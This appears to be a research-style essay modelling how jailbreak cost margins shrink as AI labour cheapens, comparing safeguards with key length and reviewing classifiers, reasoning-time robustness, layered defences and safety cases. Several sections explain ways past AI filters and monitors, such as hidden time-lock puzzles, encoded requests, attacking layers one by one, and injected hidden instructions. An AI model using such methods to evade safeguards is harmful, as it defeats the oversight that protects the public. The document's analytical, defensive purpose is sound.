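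## How fast a margin shrinks as attack labour gets cheaper

If an attacker's budget stays the same, the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the cost of the attack. Suppose the cost falls by a factor g each year. A margin of M becomes M/g after one year, M/g² after two and M/g^t after t years. The attacker can afford the attack once the margin reaches 1, which happens when g^t = M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the life of the margin:

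life in years = ln M / ln g

If an attack costs $200,000 and the attacker has $5,000, the safeguard has a margin of 40. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the attacker can afford the attack after 1.6 years (ln 40 / ln 10). If it falls threefold each year, the attacker can afford it after 3.4 years.

| Starting margin | Life if the cost falls threefold a year | Life if the cost falls tenfold a year |
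|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 40 | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 400 | 5.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 4,000 | 7.5 years | 3.6 years |

A developer who makes a safeguard ten times as expensive to break gains one year at g = 10, whether the margin started at 4 or 400. For the same reason, if the true starting cost is twice the estimate, the margin lasts only about four months longer at g = 10. But if g is 3 instead of 10, the margin lasts more than twice as long. Growth in attackers' budgets has the same effect as a fall in costs, so if budgets double each year while costs fall tenfold, g is effectively 20 and a margin of 40 lasts 1.2 years.

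### The falling price of AI labour

Nobody seems to have measured g for jailbreaks over several years, but researchers have measured how fast the price of AI labour falls. That price matters because attackers can use AI labour in place of skilled people. Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

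How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. The price of reaching a given score was falling 75-fold a year when a model first reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If so, a margin that depends on the price of the newest AI abilities will shrink fastest just after those abilities appear.

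Other measurements vary even more. Using data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3.23-fold for another.

Zhu (2026), at the University of Oxford, found much lower rates in *The Price of Intelligence*, using the posted prices of 3,208 models. Zhu measured changes in log points, which are the ln g of the margin formula. The price of a given model fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. After adjusting for the improving quality of the models on sale, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text per task, which cancelled out the lower price of text.

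| Measure of price | Yearly fall | Life of a margin of 40 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached score | 75-fold | 0.9 years |
| Roodman and Bye, overall | 13-fold | 1.4 years |
| Roodman and Bye, score first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 2.4 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 5.1 years |
| Zhu, same model over time | 1.1-fold | 37 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | none | unlimited |

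These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. An attacker whose work resembles a test question can switch to the cheapest adequate model, so the 13-fold figure is probably closer to that attacker's savings. An attacker who always needs the best available model may save little or nothing.

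Both approaches rely on benchmarks, which are imperfect. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly rate moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the 0.73 that Zhu was trying to measure. Some of the fall in prices may also come from companies selling below cost, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's post objected. An attacker benefits just as much from a subsidised price, but the subsidy may end.

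### The growing supply

The supply of AI labour is growing too. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New chips account for much of this growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models, or billions based on cheaper ones.

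Prices may not fall as supply grows, because demand may grow faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Growth that fast can't continue for long, but while it does, companies may have little reason to cut the price of their best models.

The total supply of agents hardly constrains a single attacker, since a thousand agents would be only 0.001% of a population of 100 million. The supply matters more for how many attackers can work at once, which used to depend on how many skilled people were willing to attack. There is little sign so far that ordinary people are suffering more attacks. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time,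 and a poll would miss a small rise or a few serious attacks on companies.

### Why jailbreaks have a price of their own

A company can strengthen its safeguards over time, whereas the difficulty of a science question stays fixed. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed about 40 times as long to break the later of two models released six months apart. If the price of AI labour fell 13-fold a year, six months of that decline would not have fully offset the increase. Attackers also pay for more than AI labour, including queries to the target, accounts, and checking the answers.

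Suppose an attack costs $200,000: $150,000 for labour that AI can do, $10,000 for queries and $40,000 for accounts. Each year, the labour gets 13 times cheaper, while the queries get only about 10% cheaper because the attacker can't switch from the target model to a cheaper one. The price of the accounts stays the same. The table gives the margin for an attacker with $5,000.

| Years from now | Total cost | Margin | Margin if the whole cost fell 13-fold a year |
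|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | about $60,600 | 12.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | about $49,100 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | about $47,500 | 9.5 | 0.02 |

The cost of the attack falls 3.3-fold in the first year, but the margin levels off at around 9 because the accounts alone cost eight times the attacker's budget. A developer who extrapolated from the first year would wrongly predict that the margin would run out after about three years. If accounts became ten times cheaper, the margin in the third year would drop from 9.5 to 2.3. So for a safeguard like this one, the developer should pay more attention to the price of accounts than to the price of AI.

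Costs can also fall suddenly. If someone publishes a working attack program, years of gradual decline happen in a day. A different route may also become cheaper. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading commercial models in hacking ability. If attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model after seven months, protecting the commercial model for longer than that adds nothing. At g = 10, a margin of 3.8 lasts seven months (10^(7/12) = 3.8). A margin of 40 would protect the commercial model for another year, but attackers would be using the open-weight one by then.

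### The advantage of key length

Designers of encryption also face attackers whose costs keep falling, and they have a cheap remedy. An encryption key is a secret number, and each additional bit, or binary digit, doubles how many keys are possible. If attackers have no better method than brute force, meaning that they try the keys one after another, each bit doubles their cost. To keep the margin constant, a designer needs to add

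bits per year = log₂ g

The margin shrinks by 3.3 bits a year if the cost of an attack falls tenfold annually, and by 3.7 bits if it falls 13-fold. A key that is 33 bits longer therefore makes up for a decade of tenfold falls, and encrypting a message with it takes only slightly more computing.

The starting margins are also enormous. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If an attacker can try a billion billion keys a second for a year, the margin is about 10^13, which would last 13 years at g = 10. With a 256-bit key, it would last almost 52 years. Trying keys takes computing power and no intelligence, so the 2.6-fold growth in the world's computing capacity is a better guide to this kind of attack than the 13-fold fall in the price of AI labour. Adding 1.4 bits to the key each year would offset that growth.

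This reasoning depends on nobody finding a better method than brute force. For most encryption in use, nobody can prove that no such method exists. People trust it mainly because experts have looked for one for years and failed, so AI systems that can do the experts' work also threaten the protection that long keys provide.

### HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had found a better way to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme used to prove that a message comes from a particular sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included researchers from Leiden and the Dutch research centre CWI designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard, and experts had reviewed it over two years without finding a serious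 flaw.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 in model use. The one researcher who supervised the work mostly advised on organising the project, and had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK's security is based. Earlier research had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether anyone could find one. One AI agent considered the idea and gave up on it, but a second made it work.

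Anthropic describes the result as halving the effective size of HAWK's keys. That is much worse than halving the work an attack takes, because the work grows exponentially with key size. If a scheme takes 2^128 steps to break, halving its effective key size reduces that to 2^64 steps, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The attack should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). At an assumed five cents per core-hour, that would cost about $18. The earlier method would have cost about $1.2 billion if each step cost the same.

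An attacker with $5,000 would have faced a margin of about 240,000 under the earlier method. By the formula, that margin would have lasted more than five years at g = 10, but the model eliminated it with 60 hours of work. The formula can't predict the discovery of a new method, because it assumes that the method stays the same and gets steadily cheaper.

Longer keys still protect HAWK, because the new attack takes exponentially more work as keys grow, and the larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original security, but longer keys would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK over its competitors. Its designers had relied on extra bits adding security without much overhead.

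Cryptographers were finding fatal flaws in new schemes before AI could help. SIKE, another candidate for a US standard, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The difference with HAWK was the cost of the search. Anthropic's $100,000 figure excludes the researcher's pay and anything the company spent on schemes it failed to break, but it is still a small sum for a result that two years of expert review had missed. According to Anthropic, models a year earlier couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

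Older designs with a large reserve of strength have done better. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the weakened version uses seven. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, a gain of 8 to 10 bits, but it still requires 2^105 chosen encryptions, which is far too many to be practical. The full ten-round cipher is unaffected. Unlike a carefully minimised design, a cipher with extra rounds has protection against some attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

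### Looking for a similar setting in AI safeguards

A setting as useful as key length would have to raise the cost of an attack by an amount the developer knows in advance, burden honest users little, and keep working against methods nobody has tried. AI safeguards have many settings, but none is known to meet all three conditions.

A developer can make a classifier stricter, for instance, but that makes the service worse for every customer. Anthropic's early prototype held up for two months but would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Lengthening a cryptographic key adds only a tiny amount of computing for each user.

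Adding more classifiers looks more promising. If two classifiers each independently let through 1% of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, and a third would make it one in a million. This resembles adding digits to a key. But classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to make similar mistakes, so the true figure could be close to 1% however many the developer adds. An attacker who can tell which classifier blocked a request can also work on them one at a time, so the numbers of attempts needed to beat each one add up instead of multiplying.

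Safeguards have improved. The UK AI Security Institute found a fortyfold increase in the expert time needed to break them, equivalent to about 5.3 bits. But the developer couldn't have calculated that gain beforehand, as a key designer can for brute force, and it applies only to the methods the expert tried. Anthropic's classifiers had also held up well against people before Boundary Point Jailbreaking beat them for $330 in queries. That is closer to what happened with HAWK than to a gradual fall in prices.

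### A proof about prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, a suitable prompt can trigger it. The chance of success rises with the length of the prompt. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it is therefore unsafe against an attacker who can choose the prompt.

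The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. It assumes the two parts produce noticeably different text, so a prompt can gradually shift the model towards the bad part. Suppose the bad part starts with a probability of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to have come from the bad part as from the good one. After 20 sentences, the odds of the bad part have risen by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, and the two parts are about equally likely. After 30 sentences, the bad part has a probability of 99.9%.

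Suppose better training cuts the initial weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion. The attacker then needs 30 sentences instead of 20 to reach even odds, so the improvement adds only ten sentences to the attack. With encryption, the attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of bits the defender adds to the key.

But the work needed to find a prompt depends on the kind of search, not just the prompt's length. As with the 20-part combination lock, finding 20 suitable sentences could take an astronomical number of blind attempts, but far fewer with clear feedback on each sentence. The theorem proves that a prompt exists but doesn't establish which search an attacker faces, so it gives no work factor. A real model may also not behave like a mixture of two parts, and a company can limit the length of prompts or use a separate classifier to block strange ones. The theorem is a good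 reason to doubt any claim that training alone has made a model impossible to jailbreak, but it isn't evidence that jailbreaks will take little work to find.

A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), calculates the best result any training method could achieve from a given starting model and measure of good behaviour. A developer could use this limit to judge whether better training methods are still worth looking for, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts an attacker would need either.

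### A proof about filters

Some AI safeguards use a separate filter to check prompts before the model reads them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. A standard version involves squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77, squaring 2 ten times gives 16. Someone who knows the two primes can skip most of the work by dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculating 2^4 = 16. With large primes and billions of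 squarings, the person who sets the puzzle still has this shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings in order.

In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request, and the attacker hides both the puzzle and the request in the word choices of a prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but the filter does not, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

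The result depends on time-lock puzzles being as hard as cryptographers believe, the kind of assumption that failed for HAWK. It also concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed to look for hidden puzzles in its prompts and obey what it finds. They acknowledge that such a model may be contrived, but argue that security flaws that look artificial in theory have often become real. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

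No ordinary model is known to decode prompts in this way unasked, and if an attacker had to ask for it, the filter could detect the request. A milder version of the problem already exists. Some of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested at Anthropic disguised requests in codes, which stronger models were better at reading. Whenever a model can read a code that its filter can't, an attacker has the kind of opening the theorem describes, without needing a time-lock puzzle. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that has as much computing power as the model, or to one that can inspect the model's internal workings. A company that runs its own model could use either kind of filter, though the first could be expensive. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as capable as the model might be hard to trust.

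Ball and colleagues also proved that filters on a model's answers can fail even when the filter is more powerful than the model. In their proof, the harm is hidden in the answer behind a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter could solve in a reasonable time, and it appears only when the answer takes effect in the world. This doesn't fit weapon-making instructions well, because a novice has to be able to read them, and a filter can read whatever a novice can. It fits better where the danger of an answer is hard to recognise in advance, as in their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

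## Whether defenders can raise the cost as fast as it falls

A margin of 40 lasts about 1.6 years if attacks get ten times cheaper each year and the safeguard never changes. A developer can make the margin last longer by strengthening the safeguard. The price of doing so depends on how much extra attack cost each extra dollar of defence buys, which a simple formula can describe:

cost of an attack = c × D^k

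Here D is the amount of defensive work, valued at today's prices, and c depends on how good the developer's methods are. Doubling the work doubles the cost of an attack if k = 1 and quadruples it if k = 2. If cheaper attack labour divides the cost by g each year, the developer has to multiply D by g^(1/k) annually to keep the margin constant. The table assumes that g = 10 and that the developer starts with $1 million of defensive work a year.

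| k | Yearly growth in defensive work | Work needed after three years, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100-fold | $1 trillion |
| 1 | 10-fold | $1 billion |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | $32 million |
| 3 | 2.2-fold | $10 million |

The developer's work gets cheaper too, because AI can do much of it. If the price of that work also fell tenfold a year, the developer's bill would stay level at k = 1, shrink by about two-thirds a year at k = 2, and grow tenfold a year at k = 0.5. On these assumptions, a developer with a fixed budget can keep up only if k is at least 1 or better methods keep raising c.

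### The missing exponent

Nobody has established k for a deployed system. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that few studies had examined how attack and defence trade off when both sides use more computing, and that tests with a fixed amount of computing support only limited conclusions. Building a larger model doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the benefit of size varied with the type of attack, whereas earlier research had found that attacks improve predictably with more computing.

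*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer to measuring k. In one experiment, the researchers trained small spam classifiers on examples of attacks until a test attack of fixed strength succeeded no more than 10% of the time. Larger classifiers needed less computing for this training, as a proportion of the computing originally used to build them. These results show how the computing the defender needs changes with model size, but to find k, someone would have to make the attack progressively stronger and measure how much more defence each increase required. The experiment also showed that defensive training can be wasted, since no classifier of any size reached the target after training on a weaker kind of attack.

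The UK AI Security Institute's fortyfold rise in expert time doesn't determine k either, because nobody has published what the companies spent to achieve it. If they did 40 times as much defensive work, k was 1. If they did ten times as much, it was 1.6, and if they only doubled it, 5.3. The exponent probably also changes over time. A company that has neglected its safeguards can make large gains by copying known methods, but once it has adopted them, it has to invent new ones.

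### More computing for each answer

A developer can spend more on each answer by letting the model reason for longer before it replies. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42.

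OpenAI varied how long the model reasoned and what resources the attacker had, such as the length of the passage or the number of attempts. Attackers with more resources usually succeeded more often, but with those resources held fixed, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests the success rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. OpenAI had not trained the models against these attacks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, whereas a stricter filter makes the service worse.

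The results were much less encouraging for misuse, where Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that longer reasoning helped. Another model that rewrote harmful requests consistently succeeded within a few attempts. They attribute this to the ambiguity of the requests. The attacking model often removed signs of bad intent and asked for general information, which OpenAI's policy allowed but the grader still counted as harmful. Longer reasoning can't settle what a rule should prohibit, though it can help a model apply a clear one.

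Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning settings, without knowing which one they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. With only 20 successes at each setting, the true average at the highest setting could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to nearly 4 times the average at the lowest.

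Suppose each setting used twice as much computing as the one below. The highest would then use 16 times as much as the lowest to roughly double the number of attempts needed for a success, which makes k about 0.26. If customers paid for the reasoning, each attempt would cost the attacker 16 times as much and each success about 33 times as much, making k about 1.26 in dollars. But honest customers would also pay 16 times as much for every answer, the same drawback that Laurie and Clayton found in requiring senders to do computing work for each email.

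Longer reasoning also gives attackers new ways to exploit a model. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted better. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in typical cases, because some of that reasoning looped without making progress. A company can watch for abnormally short or long reasoning, which limits how useful either is to attackers.

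Later studies found limits to the benefit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open-weight models also benefit, but that extra reasoning makes models less robust if the attacker can see it. This is probably because a longer chain of reasoning is more likely to include the harmful material. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computing helps most when a model is already robust, and suggests training on attacked data first to increase the benefit. Longer reasoning therefore seems to add to good safety training rather than replace it. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues reported that higher reasoning settings generally made commercial models harder to jailbreak.

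### Better and cheaper classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Testers could sometimes split or disguise a harmful exchange so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous alone. Anthropic's newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses a classifier that reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing.

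This increased the compute needed to run the classifiers by 50%, so the team added a lighter check that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the heavier classifier. In the final version, the lighter check is a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the guarded model already produces as it writes. Anthropic estimates that, for one open-weight model, a probe needs about 1/20,000 as many calculations as a small separate classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

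The table compares the four designs Anthropic tested. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing, relative to the older classifiers | High-risk flaws found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
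| Request and answer read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing that the older classifiers use. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the older design in the table added about as much, the final version adds about 0.8%. On refusals, the final version's 0.05% is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but only a little below the 0.073% for the older design in these tests.

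The evidence of greater strength is less convincing than the evidence of savings. At the older design's flaw rate, testers would have expected 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Four of the older design's flaws were universal jailbreaks, which got answers to all eight questions. At that rate, a test as small as the final one would have found no universal jailbreaks about a third of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, also got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers in a later test.

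Anthropic cut the computing bill about 29-fold with no sign that protection had suffered. This raises c rather than D in the formula, because the gain came from a better design. Such improvements can offset a fall in attack costs without more spending, but a developer can't count on making one every year.

### The arithmetic of layers

Cheaper classifiers also let defenders afford several. Suppose a system has three independent layers, and each lets through one attempt in 1,000. An attacker who learns only whether an attempt got past all three needs an average of 1,000³, or a billion, attempts, which cost $10 million at $0.01 each. An attacker who can test each layer alone needs about 3,000 attempts, which cost $30. Adding a fourth layer raises the cost to $10 billion for the first attacker, but only to $40 for the second.

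McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that layered safeguards can fail when an attacker can target each layer separately. A company can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, though honest users then learn less about what went wrong.

Layers that make similar mistakes offer less protection even if the attacker can't separate them. Suppose an attempt that passes the first layer has a one in ten chance of passing each of the others. The attacker then needs 100,000 attempts (1,000 × 10 × 10) instead of a billion. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said that even layers with quite different designs tend to be correlated, so a few strong ones are probably better than many weak ones.

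Gleave prefers to combine a monitor that reads the model's private reasoning and its answer with training that makes the model reason about whether to refuse. FAR.AI's testers can usually jailbreak a model, but they find it hard to stop the model from spelling out the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can detect it. This is another reason for a company to keep that reasoning private.

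Anthropic found that scores from its probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. Gleave worries that probes make defences more alike, because they depend on the guarded model's internal signals. Both could be right, since a probe may add variety to a set of outside classifiers while sharing some blind spots with the model it guards.

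### Automated attacks as a defence

A developer can also use automated attacks to find weaknesses before outsiders do. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to test the browsing agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the instruction. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

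The company's advantages include its computing power, its access to the model's internals and private reasoning, and its ability to turn a discovery into a fix that protects every customer. Gleave notes that retraining a separate classifier is cheap, while retraining the main model is slow and expensive.

OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every main model since GPT-5.3. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on their hardest test of direct prompt injection as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier, with no loss of general ability. If attacks get ten times cheaper in a year, they get about 2.2 times cheaper in four months, so a sixfold gain would more than offset that. But the sixfold gain is in failure rates for prompt injection on a fixed test, not in work factors for getting dangerous help. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05%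 of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but OpenAI had trained it to resist GPT-Red, so an attacker with different methods might do better.

An attacker needs only one weakness that the developer missed, so the benefit of the developer's search depends on what it leaves behind. Suppose a model has one weakness that an attempt finds one time in 100, another that an attempt finds one time in 1,000, another at one in 10,000, and so on. A developer who makes ten times as many attempts typically finds and fixes one more weakness, and an attacker's search then takes about ten times as long, which corresponds to k = 1.

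The developer gains much less if the harder weaknesses are more numerous. Suppose one weakness gives the attacker a one in 100 chance per attempt, ten others give one in 1,000 each, 100 more give one in 10,000 each, and so on for several more groups. Each group as a whole gives a 1% chance per attempt, so removing one group hardly helps while several remain, and k is close to zero. Training on the attacks can help more if the model also becomes resistant to similar attacks that nobody has tried. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real model.

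### Two views of the contest

FAR.AI blames weak safeguards on the companies that have them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Every weakness FAR.AI found in Grok and Gemini belonged to a known class of attack, and other companies already defended against each class. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Grok and Gemini also have strong safeguards in biology, which suggests that their developers know how to build good safeguards but gave other subjects a lower priority.

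After a decade of expecting attackers to win, Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage "with the right technologies", at least against people who want detailed help over a long conversation. Such an attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without triggering a monitor. The defender may need to detect the attack only once, which reverses the attacker's usual advantage. Gleave still expects a determined expert to find a universal jailbreak for the best systems within weeks, and is more pessimistic about hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests look alike. Attackers will also spend more on jailbreaks as models become more capable.

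Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute has answered each improvement in safeguards with better attacks, emphasises that attackers can adapt. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. The institute's later success against GPT-5.6 supports that warning.

The two views overlap more than they conflict. Davies, like FAR.AI, credits the progress so far to companies' investment, and FAR.AI acknowledges that passing its test doesn't make a model secure. FAR.AI has good evidence that the weakest companies could catch up by using known methods, which would stop many attackers. That evidence doesn't establish that the leading companies can keep raising the cost of attacks after they have used those methods. Davies's experience suggests that the leaders will have to keep inventing new methods,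 though it can't show that they will fail.

### From attacker effort to risk

If nobody knows how long a margin will last, a developer can measure it continually and act before it runs out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want to cause large-scale harm.

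Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person completes and how long it takes. Banning red-teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer adds time to their totals for each ban they would have received, based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account.

The next step is to estimate how many people would put up with the delay. Suppose a project needs r requests, and a novice using an unguarded model makes Q requests a day. The project takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the measured time spent getting round the safeguards. The yearly risk is

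risk = a × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, H is the average harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this risk with the guarded model and again with no AI model at all. The difference is the risk the model adds.

Suppose 50 people a year attempt a project that needs 60 requests, made at two a day. The safeguards add a day of effort per request, and anyone who persists to the end has a 10% chance of success.

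| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 365 | 0.4% | 0.02 | none |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Guarded model | 90 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Guarded model, jailbreaking ten times faster | 36 | 16% | 0.8 | 0.78 |

If the developer's limit is 0.1 added successes a year, the guarded model is acceptable at first. When jailbreaking becomes ten times faster, the added risk also rises about tenfold and exceeds the limit. The two changes are similar in size only by coincidence, since the increase in risk depends on how many people would give up between day 36 and day 90. A further tenfold speedup would change little, because only six days of extra effort remain.

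Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release. Red-teamers go on searching for months and look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. The developer buys a jailbreak if a novice could afford it. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

They also simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless overnight. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to complete their projects. A one-month response would be fast enough, as would Anthropic's 18-day repair of Fable 5. On this approach, a margin only has to last long enough for the developer to notice that it is shrinking and respond.

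Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, for instance, that a public jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. It also assumes that the red-teamers are more capable than the novices and at least as well equipped. For them to be as well equipped now, a developer would have to give them the best automated attackers a novice could rent or download. Otherwise the measured delays would overestimate the delays novices face. The approach also works poorly for harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, such as some cyberattacks, because the damage could be done before the developer responds.
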